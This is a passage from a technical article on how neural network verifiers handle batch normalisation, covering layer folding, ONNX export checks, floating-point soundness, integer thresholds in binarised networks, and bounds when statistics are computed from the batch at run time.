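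The proof that the condition is necessary uses this last situation. If an activation function receives the same values as N, folding would alter its input, and no weights on the path could restore the original values. Yvinec and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient by giving an algorithm, BaN-OFF, which folds the layer into the weights on one side and reverses the change on any side branches.

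The theorem applies to layers with arbitrary values, but particular values sometimes allow further rewriting. For example, if b is zero and a is positive, the scale can pass through a ReLU, since ReLU(ah) = a ReLU(h).

Anyone who implements the method for a verifier should also check the published formulas, because some cases need more care than they provide:

- The formula for backward folding applies the shift to every incoming branch. This is correct for concatenation but counts the shift twice at an addition.
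- The formula for the forward bias leaves out the weights in front of the term containing μ. The whole shift β − aμ must be multiplied by them.
- The paper lists pooling among the operations that scaling can cross. Max pooling allows this only if a is not negative. With pixels 1 and 3 and a = −1, pooling first gives −3, while scaling first gives −1.
- The paper writes the denominator of batch normalisation as σ + ε instead of √(σ² + ε). For σ² = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, these are 0.011 and about 0.033, so the scale would be three times too large in a network that uses the standard formula.

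The paper also treats a convolution as a general affine map Wx + b and does not discuss zero padding. This is correct for matrices, because a matrix layer can have a different bias at each pixel. But a convolution has only one bias per channel, so it cannot always represent the folded result.

The simple method already removes the layer from many common networks. On three large ResNet image classifiers (50, 101 and 152 layers), it saved the same running time as BaN-OFF. On a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, the simple method cut running time by 30.6% and BaN-OFF by 35.0%. A layer that cannot be folded is rarely a serious obstacle to verification, since DNNV can still turn it into a separate convolution. A verifier that handles convolutions does not need the layer to meet the condition for complete removal.

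### What to check in an exported ONNX file

Engineers usually train a network in a library such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX for verification. Before relying on a result, they should check what function the exported file represents.

A tool must first check that each *BatchNormalization* node has `training_mode` set to 0. If it is 1, a tool that folds the stored mean and variance will verify the wrong function. For *Dropout*, `training_mode` is an input to the node, not a fixed attribute. If it is false or absent, dropout is the identity and a tool can delete the node, whatever the drop probability.

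The statistics stored in the inputs `input_mean` and `input_var` also need checking. They should hold one value per channel and match the statistics of the network that will be used. If every mean is exactly 0 and every variance exactly 1, they may never have been updated, because PyTorch initialises them to those values. The ε in the file also matters, especially in channels with a small variance.

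An exporter may already have folded batch normalisation into the convolutions, leaving the verifier nothing to remove. This is likely if the training code contains batch normalisation but the exported file has no such nodes, and convolutions that had no bias now have one. The verifier's result then applies to the folded network, but the engineer may be planning to use the original.

Comparing the original network's outputs in evaluation mode with the exported file's outputs on the same inputs catches most mistakes. Images with detail near the edges help reveal padding errors. If the output for an input changes by more than rounding error when it is run in a batch with others instead of alone, this suggests that batch statistics are active. If repeated runs on the same input differ by more than rounding error, dropout may be active.

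### Which tools still need the layer removed

NNV does the merging itself, so a user can supply a network that still contains batch normalisation layers. The statement that Neurify and Marabou lack explicit support dates from 2021 and applies to the versions of that time. It is unclear from CORA's overview page whether CORA accepts these layers in an imported network.

DNNV cannot run every leading verifier. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reviewed twelve complete verifiers, which can settle any case they support given enough time and memory. DNNV supported nine of them, including Marabou, nnenum and VeriNet. It did not support α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, or two other tools that run on graphics processors, BaDNB and MN-BaB.

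A user can still fold a network for one of these tools, because DNNV can convert its internal version of the network back into an ONNX file. Any verifier that supports the remaining operations can load that file. Folding in advance is therefore a reasonable default when a tool's support for batch normalisation is unclear.

A small test also shows whether a tool handles the layer correctly. The test uses a network with one batch normalisation layer and an input set containing a single point, so the bounds should equal the ordinary output at that point, apart from rounding. The layer in the worked example above would do, with expected outputs of 2.5 and −5 at x = (2, 1). If the tool ignores the stored statistics, its bounds will clearly differ from these values.

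### Folding and floating-point arithmetic

Folding preserves the function exactly only in real arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can make the folded network's outputs differ from the original's, because folding changes both the stored weights and the sequence of operations.

Folding batch normalisation into the preceding weight can change a network's answer because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the weight is 0.333, the input is 7, and batch normalisation multiplies by 0.333 with no shift. The original network computes 0.333 × 7 = 2.331, rounds it to 2.33, then multiplies by 0.333 and rounds to 0.776. Folding first multiplies the two factors and rounds the product to 0.111, so the folded network outputs 0.111 × 7 = 0.777. If the boundary between two classes lies at 0.7765, the two networks classify the input differently.

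Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are usually tiny. On small test networks, Yvinec and colleagues found that folding changed the 1,000 output values by at most 0.000001 in total. They also report that folding their trained image classifiers left the predictions unchanged.

A difference this small matters only when the verified margin is also small. Suppose a verifier proves that the right class always wins by at least 0.01 in the folded network. If the original network's outputs differ from the folded network's by no more than 0.000001 in total, the right class still wins by at least 0.009999. But Yvinec and colleagues measured the difference on particular inputs, and a proof about the original network would need a bound that holds for every input in the set.

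Small rounding differences can also have large effects in a network designed to exploit them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain every output of the network computed with real numbers, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretically sound interval bounds can still miss an output of the deployed program, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

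To test real verifiers, they hid a small detector in an MNIST classifier. One version adds 512 ones, then a very large number ω, and finally −ω. In that order, the total is 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is too small to change it and is lost in rounding, so the total is 0. The classifier works normally when the total is 512 and gives wrong answers when it is 0. Other detectors respond to different orders of addition or to the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

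In some settings the hidden behaviour completely replaced the normal behaviour. One network was 98.11% accurate when PyTorch processed ten images at a time on a graphics processor, and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time. Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. Every configuration missed the 512-ones detector and the one based on precision. All ten caught the easiest order-based detector, and four caught another of intermediate difficulty. None of the deployment settings they tried triggered the 512-ones detector, though a different order of addition would.

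These networks show what an attacker could do, but not how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof. Their classifier has two convolutional layers and a fully connected one, and its description mentions no batch normalisation, so the experiment does not test folding. The theory still applies to folding. Interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the exact order, precision and rounding of a deterministic program. Bounds computed on a folded network follow the folded program, so they do not automatically cover the original one.

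Another approach is to verify the program code itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 912 small C programs, 450 known in advance to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks. They ran eight general software verifiers on the benchmark, allowing 900 seconds of processor time per program. Unlike most neural network verifiers, these tools are meant to model floating-point arithmetic exactly.

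On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct answers, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. In later tests, the 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

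The benchmark includes 12 properties of batch normalisation, all for layers with 2 to 10 values. Four concern monotonicity (whether a larger input gives a larger output) and eight concern symmetry. The tools did better on single layers than on whole networks, averaging 42% correct and 4% wrong across all layer types. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the 296 programs with networks from reinforcement learning, which have 64 to 256 neurons per layer.

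Manino and colleagues also checked whether results from neural network verifiers carry over to C code. ONNX does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, so they chose one by converting networks from the verification competition into C. They then ran the C programs on the inputs that verifiers had reported as violating a property. In 2 of 208 cases, none of the reported inputs violated the property in the C program. They tested conversion from ONNX to C, not folding, but the result shows that a rewrite can change a verdict even if it is equivalent in real arithmetic.

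None of these three papers compares a verifier's results on the same network before and after folding. They show that folding can change outputs slightly and that small numerical changes can reverse a verdict, but they do not measure how often folding itself reverses one.

Users can reduce the risk by deploying the same folded file that they verified. Differences in hardware, precision and order of addition remain, but folding no longer adds to them. If they must deploy the original network, they can at least run every reported counterexample on it. They cannot check a proof this way, because it covers infinitely many inputs, so a proof with a very small margin deserves particular caution.

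## Binarised networks: batch normalisation as an integer threshold

Folding removes batch normalisation by changing the weights of a neighbouring layer. This does not suit a binarised network, whose weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1. If a = 0.25, folding turns the weights into 0.25 and −0.25. Engineers use binarised networks on small devices because each weight needs only one bit of memory and fast bit operations can replace most of the arithmetic, but folding would lose both advantages.

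*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual hidden layer as a linear step with weights of +1 and −1, batch normalisation with fixed statistics, and a sign function that returns −1 for negative numbers and +1 otherwise. The layer uses real numbers internally but outputs only signs, so a single integer threshold per neuron can replace the batch normalisation.

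### From a normalised sum to a count

In a binarised neuron with n inputs, each input multiplied by its weight is +1 or −1. If k of these products are +1, the other n − k are −1, so their sum is s = 2k − n. Batch normalisation turns s into a(s − μ) + β, where a = γ/√(σ² + ε), and the neuron outputs +1 when this is at least zero.

If γ is positive, dividing by a gives s ≥ μ − β/a. Replacing s with 2k − n gives

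k ≥ t, with t = (n + μ − β/a)/2.

Since k is a whole number, we can round t up without changing the function. If γ is negative, dividing by a reverses the inequality, so the condition is k ≤ t and we round t down. If γ = 0, the normalised value is always β, so the neuron outputs the sign of β. A bias b₀ in the linear step only replaces μ with μ − b₀.

Suppose a neuron has five terms, with μ = 0.4, √(σ² + ε) = 2 and β = −0.2. With γ = 0.5, a is 0.25 and t = (5 + 0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 3.1, so the neuron outputs +1 when at least four terms are +1. With γ = −0.5, t = (5 + 0.4 − 0.8)/2 = 2.3, so it outputs +1 when at most two are. Computing every case directly gives the same answer:

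| Terms equal to +1 | Sum | Normalised value, γ = 0.5 | Output | Normalised value, γ = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −1.55 | −1 | 1.15 | +1 |
| 1 | −3 | −1.05 | −1 | 0.65 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.55 | −1 | 0.15 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.35 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.45 | +1 | −0.85 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.95 | +1 | −1.35 | −1 |

A tool that only handles "at least" constraints can still represent the neuron with negative γ. "At most two of five terms are +1" means the same as "at least three are −1", so reversing the signs of the weights is enough.

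Some neurons reduce to a simple logical condition. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. With their batch normalisation values, the threshold t is about 0.37, which rounds up to 1, so the neuron outputs +1 when x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1.

### Solving the counting constraints

Narodytska and colleagues used this integer threshold to write a whole binarised network as a logical formula, which they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula, can then look for a permitted input that the network misclassifies. The network is not robust if the solver finds one, and is robust on that input set if the solver proves that none exists. The method is inconclusive only when the solver runs out of time or memory. On a network with five fully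 connected layers, it gave a definite answer for up to 95% of the images they considered.

Ordinary SAT solvers accept only clauses, which state that at least one of several things is true. In the encoding that early verifiers used, turning "at least b of n terms" into clauses takes a number of extra variables and clauses proportional to n × b. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, instead extended a solver to work with the counting constraint itself. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of the terms whose values it already knows. For the neuron above that needs four of five terms, it can make these deductions:

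- If four terms are +1, the output is +1.
- If two terms are −1, the output is −1, because at most three can be +1.
- If the output must be +1 and one term is −1, the other four must be +1.
- If the output must be −1 and three terms are +1, the other two must be −1.

MiniSatCS had a lower mean solving time than every other solver in all their comparisons, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100.

The first layer needs special treatment because pixels are not binary. Jia and Rinard's networks first round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step. For their MNIST networks, which took pixel values between 0 and 1, the step was 0.61, leaving at most three brightness levels. The solver represents each level as a sum of true-or-false variables, so the first layer also becomes a count.

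The last layer has no sign function because the network must compare class scores. Jia and Rinard gave all its outputs the same γ and variance, so that comparing two classes still reduces to a count. A small CIFAR-10 network reached 55.22% accuracy this way, compared with 54.74% with separate values for each output. Removing batch normalisation from the last layer lowered accuracy to 52.04%.

They also used 0 and 1 for activations instead of −1 and +1. This changes the constants in t but not the derivation, and it makes zero padding simple because zero is now a permitted value.

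### Training networks for the solver

A faster solver was not enough. Jia and Rinard also changed the training so that the constraints would be easier to solve.

One change, BinMask, sets many weights to zero, which removes their terms from the counts. The earlier method zeroed weights whose real values were small, and it left the convolutional layers much denser than the largest fully connected layer. BinMask trains a separate on-off mask for each weight and spreads the zeros more evenly. On a small MNIST network, BinMask zeroed slightly more of the weights than the earlier method (84% compared with 81%), but the mean solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

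The other change penalises constraint bounds above 5. The bound depends on the weights and the batch normalisation values, so training can lower it by adjusting γ and β as well as the weights. A low bound helps because the solver can deduce the output from the values of fewer terms. MiniSatCS writes its constraints as "at most b", so the output is determined once more than b terms are true. On a large MNIST network, the average bound fell from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. Accuracy fell much further on CIFAR-10, from 53.91% to 35.17%, although accuracy under a standard adversarial attack rose from 15.32% to 24.69%.

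Jia and Rinard compared their networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same architectures. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. The table shows their results for the larger architecture, with perturbation size measured as the maximum change per pixel.

| Data and perturbation | Network | Mean time per image | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
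|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Binarised | 0.11 s | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0 |
| | Real-valued | 157 s | 98.95% | 95.6% | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Binarised | 0.12 s | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0 |
| | Real-valued | 204 s | 97.54% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Binarised | 0.18 s | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0 |
| | Real-valued | 366 s | 61.41% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Binarised | 0.18 s | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0 |
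| | Real-valued | 422 s | 42.81% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarised networks across both architectures. However, the binarised network has higher verified accuracy in only two rows, and in both the real-valued network timed out often enough to account for the difference. With the smaller architecture, the real-valued network had higher verified accuracy at all four settings. The real-valued figures come from a different paper and, for the large network, cover only 1,000 images.

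These measurements date from 2020. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that is about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved all 960 robustness queries in a benchmark, but the slowest query took 75 seconds with the new solver and 309 with MiniSatCS. The new solver can also write a proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. This process certified 124 of the 125 queries that had no counterexample.

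During development, the proofs exposed a bug that made the solver draw wrong conclusions from counting constraints. The team says this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. However, the constraints in this system start from an integer bias, so if someone rounds t the wrong way for a negative γ while preparing the formula, the checker will certify a correct proof about the wrong network.

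### Star sets for continuous inputs

Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability*, object that rounding the inputs leaves out infinitely many possible ones. This is a gap if the deployed network accepts unrounded pixels. It does not affect Jia and Rinard's networks, because the network they verify includes the rounding step, which turns every real image into one of the rounded images. However, the network must then work with coarser inputs.

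Ivashchenko and colleagues extended NNV to handle continuous inputs. Their method passes star sets through batch normalisation using the exact affine rule, then handles the sign function. When a neuron's range lies on one side of zero, its output is constant. When the range includes both signs, the exact method splits the set in two, as it does for a ReLU. The approximate method keeps one set and replaces the output with a new unknown between −1 and 1, which discards the output's relation to the input. The example neuron with γ = 0.5 would split at s = 1.2. This threshold is not rounded to 3, because with continuous inputs s can take any value in between.

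They compared the method with Marabou, which also accepts continuous inputs, on a fully connected MNIST network with 220 neurons. At a perturbation bound of 1, both star methods settled all 46 cases in under a second each. Marabou left eight unsettled after 5,000 seconds and averaged 1,809 seconds on the 25 cases it proved robust. On a network with 1,220 neurons, the exact method settled all 50 cases at every bound, while Marabou settled none.

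The two tools also gave contradictory results. At a bound of 1, Marabou reported that 13 cases were not robust, while the star method found only four. Ivashchenko and colleagues examined one disagreement at a smaller bound, where Marabou gave no counterexample, and concluded that the network was robust. They contacted Marabou's developers but had not found the cause when they submitted the paper. At least one tool gave wrong answers, so the speed comparison is hard to interpret.

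The star method did much worse on Jia and Rinard's convolutional networks. The exact version ran out of time and memory. The approximate version settled 10% to 15% of 500 MNIST cases and 57% to 66% of 500 CIFAR-10 cases, according to the paper's table (its text gives about 88% for CIFAR-10). Jia and Rinard's tool settled all of them and was faster, but it had the advantage of rounded inputs and networks trained for its solver.

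### Integer programming

An integer program optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Let z be 1 if the example neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. With γ = 0.5, two inequalities describe it:

k ≥ 4z and k ≤ 3 + 2z.

The inequalities require k to be 4 or 5 when z = 1 and between 0 and 3 when z = 0. But solvers usually begin by letting z take fractional values. For k = 3, the inequalities then allow any z from 0 to 0.75, although the correct value is 0. Over many neurons, these errors make the bounds very loose, so the solver has to explore many separate cases.

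*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses the same kind of inequalities with integer biases and does not treat batch normalisation separately. Its formulation can still represent batch normalisation once the threshold is known. In the example, k ≥ 4 means s ≥ 3, so a bias of −3 replaces the normalisation.

The improved method solves one program covering all wrong classes, where earlier versions solved a separate program for each. It also searches the network layer by layer for neurons whose output cannot change and for pairs of neurons that cannot take certain values together. Adding these facts as constraints tightens the bounds.

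The experiments covered nine fully connected MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, with a limit on the total change across all pixels and a one-hour time limit per case. Of the 445 cases, the layer-by-layer constraints raised the number solved from 376 to 431 and cut the average time from 211.7 to 25.5 seconds. On the largest network, the average total change that could be verified rose from 2.17 to 3.88, which is still less than turning four of the 784 pixels from black to white.

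The same program also works with other measures of change. When Kim and Luedtke limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, they could verify changes averaging 0.032 on one network, about a tenth of Jia and Rinard's largest MNIST perturbation. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, since Kim and Luedtke did not train theirs to be robust or easy to verify.

### What the integer form gains and where it stops

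Because the thresholds are integers, a proof can remain valid after small changes to the stored statistics. In the example with γ = 0.5, the threshold remains 4 for 0.2 < μ ≤ 2.2 if the other values are fixed. If recomputing the statistics changes no threshold or constant output, the hidden layers compute the same function, and the proof remains valid as long as the last layer is also unchanged.

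Using an integer threshold also avoids most of the floating-point problems that affect folded networks, because counting involves no rounding error, but only if the deployed program uses the integer thresholds too. If β were −0.15 in the example and three terms were equal to +1, the normalised value would be exactly 0 and the output +1. A program that computes the normalisation in floating point could get a tiny negative number and output −1.

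The derivation needs a sign function after the normalisation. A ReLU would also pass on the size of a positive value, so the scale a would still matter. It also needs terms that add up to whole numbers. With real-valued weights or inputs there is still a threshold on s, but we cannot round it or treat it as a count. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) describes a formulation that accepts real-valued inputs by mixing real and integer variables.

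Finally, μ and σ² must be fixed. If the network computes them from the current batch, the threshold t depends on the other inputs in that batch. In the example, a batch mean of 0.4 gives a threshold of 4, but a mean of 0.1 with the same variance gives a threshold of 3.

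## Batch normalisation with statistics computed at run time

Batch normalisation is easy to bound only when its mean and variance are constants, which they are not if the network computes them from the inputs it is processing. This can happen by accident, when an engineer deploys a network still in training mode. It also happens deliberately in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to new data while it is in use.

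Stored statistics describe the training data and may not fit foggy or noisy images, which can change the average and spread of the values inside the network. The simplest remedy is to use the mean and variance of the test batch instead. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls this a common strategy, and its experiments suggest that updating the statistics improves accuracy overall. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, gives 200 as a common batch size for CIFAR-C, a set of artificially corrupted CIFAR images. Larger batches give less noisy statistics. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared batches of 32, 128 and 512 images under 12 combinations of corruption and severity, and found that the accuracy of a method that only replaces the statistics rose with batch size in all 12.

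Some methods keep a moving average over test batches, so an output also depends on earlier batches. Others, such as TENT, also adjust parameters like γ and β as they process each batch. A proof about one batch then does not apply to the next, because the network has changed.

### The batch as a joint input

With batch statistics, the network is a function F(x₁, …, xₙ) that takes n inputs and returns n outputs. A robustness claim about x₁ needs a set of permitted values for every member of the batch:

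for all x₁ in X₁, …, xₙ in Xₙ, the first output of F gives the right class.

If X₂ contains a single image, the claim covers only batches with that image in second place. If X₂ contains every valid image, the claim also covers any valid image an attacker might put there. *MedBN* (2024), a paper on defending adapted networks, divides the batch into benign and malicious images. A verifier could use the same division, fixing the benign images and letting the malicious ones vary.

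When x₁ changes, the first batch normalisation layer computes a new mean and variance, which changes the values inside the network for all n images in the batch, even if the other input images are fixed. The verifier therefore has to track sets of possible values for the whole batch. A batch of 200 CIFAR images, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, has 614,400 input values.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a different problem. It groups separate inputs to check them together, but each input's output does not depend on the other inputs.

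### A batch of two

Suppose a batch contains two values, x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ = 1, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.00001. This ε is the default in ONNX, which also divides by n when it computes the variance, as this example does. The mean is (x₁ + 1)/2, so the centred value of x₁ is

d = x₁ − (x₁ + 1)/2 = (x₁ − 1)/2,

which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The centred value of x₂ is −d. The variance is therefore d², and the normalised value of x₁ is

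y₁ = d/√(d² + ε).

The layer is no longer affine. The output y₁ is 0 at x₁ = 1 and almost 1 at x₁ = 2, so an affine layer would give about 0.5 at x₁ = 1.5, but y₁ is 0.9999 there.

A verifier might bound the numerator and the denominator separately. The numerator lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The denominator is smallest at d = 0, where it equals √0.00001 ≈ 0.00316, so the quotient is bounded by about ±158. This bound is sound but very loose, because it combines d = 0.5 in the numerator with d = 0 in the denominator. If the verifier also treats x₁ and the mean as independent, the numerator's range grows to [−1.5, 1.5] and the bound to about ±474.

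The true range is just inside ±1. Writing y₁ in terms of x₁ gives

y₁ = (x₁ − 1)/√((x₁ − 1)² + 4ε),

which is close to a step from −1 to 1 at x₁ = 1:

| x₁ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1.000 | −0.998 | −0.845 | 0 | 0.845 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

When the two values are nearly equal, the layer divides their small difference by a similarly small standard deviation, so the output is almost as large as it can be. The slope at x₁ = 1 is 1/(2√ε), or about 158. We would get the loose bound if the function kept this slope up to x₁ = 2.

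The output for x₂ is −y₁, so it drops from almost 1 to almost −1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 2, although x₂ never changes. A proof that covers only changes to x₂ would not cover this effect.

### Samuelson's inequality

The bound of ±1 is a case of Samuelson's inequality, by which no value in a group of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean. To prove it, let dᵢ = xᵢ − μ. These differences add up to zero, so d₁ = −(d₂ + … + dₙ). The square of a sum of n − 1 numbers is at most n − 1 times the sum of their squares, which gives

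d₁² ≤ (n − 1)(d₂² + … + dₙ²).

All n squares together add up to nσ², so the last bracket equals nσ² − d₁². Substituting this and collecting the terms in d₁² gives nd₁² ≤ n(n − 1)σ², and hence

d₁² ≤ (n − 1)σ².

The normalised value is d₁/√(σ² + ε), so its size is at most √(n − 1) × σ/√(σ² + ε). This is less than √(n − 1) because ε makes the denominator larger than σ. For other values of γ and β, the output stays within |γ|√(n − 1) of β.

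The limit is 1 for n = 2, as in the example, and 0 for n = 1, because a single value equals its own mean. Every such layer in a fully connected network that processes one input at a time would therefore output β, whatever the input.

The inequality holds for any inputs, so loose bounds from earlier layers cannot widen this bound. But the bound also does not tighten when the input set shrinks, and it grows with n. In a convolutional layer, n is the number of positions in all the images combined. For 128 images and a channel of 32 × 32 positions, n is 131,072 and the bound is about ±362.

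If the other values in the batch can be anything, no bound on the normalised value of x₁ for a single layer is tighter than ±√(n − 1). Setting all the other values to x₁ − t, with a large enough t, brings the normalised value as close to √(n − 1) as we like. Smaller positive values of t give everything between 0 and that limit, and negative values of t give the negative half of the range. The bound is therefore the same for every x₁, so a useful guarantee has to restrict the other values in the batch.

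### Using the spread of the fixed members

The separate bound failed in the example because the variance could be zero. Several fixed members with different values prevent this. If k of the n values are fixed and have variance s² among themselves, then

σ² ≥ (k/n)s²,

because their squared distances from any point add up to at least ks².

If two values are fixed at 0 and 4 and x₁ lies in [1.9, 2.1], the fixed values have a variance of 4, so the variance σ² of all three is at least (2/3) × 4, or about 2.67. The centred value of x₁ is (2x₁ − 4)/3, which lies within ±0.067. Dividing by √2.67 bounds the normalised value by about ±0.041, very close to its true range. Samuelson's inequality gives ±1.41. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

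When the other values are fixed, x₁'s own output always rises with x₁, so evaluating it at the two ends of x₁'s interval gives its exact range. Checking only the ends is unsound for the other outputs. For example, if x₁ varies over [−4, 2] in the same batch, the normalised value of the member fixed at 4 is about 1.22 at both ends but about 1.41 at x₁ = 0. It is close to Samuelson's limit of √2 at that point because the other two values are both 0.

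Both methods become harder to use in deeper layers, where the members that were fixed at the input also vary.

### The 2020 attack experiment

Before researchers studied these dependencies as a security problem, one experiment suggested that batch statistics make networks more robust. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) trained image classifiers and attacked them with small changes to the pixels. Without retraining the classifiers, they compared their accuracy using stored statistics and using statistics computed from the attacked batch.

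On MNIST, accuracy under a standard attack rose from about 7% to 69%. The table shows results for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps to increase the network's error.

| Data | No attack, stored | No attack, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
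| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 58.7% | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

Awais and colleagues attribute the gain to statistics from the attacked batch, which correct for the shift that the attack causes in the distribution of values inside the network. Statistics from clean images no longer fit the shifted values. The formula makes this explanation plausible. If an attack adds 3 to a neuron's value for every image, the batch mean also rises by 3 and the normalised values stay the same. With a stored mean, the shift would remain after normalisation.

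The experiment shows that the choice of statistics strongly affects how well particular attacked images fool a network, but it does not prove that any image is robust. Finding a misclassified version of an image proves that the image is not robust, while a failed attack leaves the question open. The 69% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy for those batches, and the true figure could be much lower. Results also vary between the attacks in the paper, with the Carlini-Wagner attack leaving MNIST accuracy at 46.2% with batch statistics. It is also unclear from the description whether the attacks were recomputed against the network in batch-statistics mode. If they were not, they may have been less effective because the images were designed to fool a different function.

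The result also depends on the composition of the batch. The statistics came from batches of 128 images that were themselves under attack. If a neuron's value shifts by 3 for only one of those images, the mean in a fully connected layer moves by 3/128, and the correction nearly disappears. The paper reports that accuracy falls towards zero with small batches, which is why it proposed a different normalisation layer instead of recommending batch statistics.

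### Attacks through other members of the batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that batch statistics also let an attacker cause an image to be misclassified without changing it, by adding malicious images to its batch. The attacker knows the network, can see the other images, and repeatedly adjusts the malicious ones so that the resulting statistics shift the target image's prediction towards a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet photographs, targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious.

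In the main tests, the malicious images could be any valid images. A proof that lets only the target image vary slightly does not cover this attack, which changes other images in the batch and leaves the target unchanged. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) also works through the shared mean and variance, but there the attacker also adds a trigger to the victim images.

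Wu and colleagues combine the batch statistics with the stored ones as one defence. This could also help a verifier, because a positive stored variance keeps the denominator away from zero. In the two-value example, suppose the stored mean and variance are both 1 and the layer averages them equally with the batch's. The centred value of x₁ becomes 0.75(x₁ − 1), and the variance is at least 0.5. Bounding the centred value and the variance separately now gives about ±1.06, while the true range is about ±0.95. Samuelson's inequality no longer applies, since the mean and variance are not those of the batch, but the simple bound is tight enough without it.

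### What verifiers can handle

No published verifier appears to give sound bounds for batch normalisation with batch statistics. The exact rule that Tran and colleagues proved for ImageStars assumes statistics from the full training set. TorchLean's *BatchNorm operator bounds (IBP + affine)*, part of a library for the proof assistant Lean, likewise covers only frozen statistics.

The closest work concerns layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Layer normalisation applies the same formula to the d features of a single input instead of to one neuron's values across a batch. Its output depends only on that input, but it still divides by a standard deviation that changes with the input.

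*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes the problem of the ±158 bound in this setting. When the range of a centred value includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero, which can make the final bounds loose. The paper removes the division by the standard deviation from the network, which made the bounds significantly tighter. Accuracy was slightly lower on one text dataset and slightly higher on another.

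*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division in layer normalisation. It proves that a layer-normalised value over d features is at most √(d − 1) in size, which is Samuelson's inequality with features in place of batch members. The paper uses this limit to tighten bounds from constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are like CORA's polynomial zonotopes but with constraints on the unknowns. After each layer normalisation, the width of a value's range is at most 2|γ|√(d − 1), however loose the earlier bounds were. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this is about 55 when γ = 1. The paper proves this limit fully, but its results for deeper layers also rely on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are not fully proven.

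The same inequality would apply to a verifier that represents the whole batch as one input, but that verifier would also need to track how the batch members' values depend on each other through every normalisation layer. Until such a tool exists, an engineer who needs a proof can switch the network to fixed statistics and verify that version, but must then deploy it with fixed statistics too.

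## Certified training: which batch statistics to use for the bounds

Certified training trains a network on a loss computed from bounds over perturbed inputs, so that the finished network is easier to verify. No published verifier appears to bound batch normalisation soundly when the batch statistics change with the perturbation, so researchers compute the statistics from chosen inputs at each training step and then treat them as constants. Methods differ in which inputs they use.

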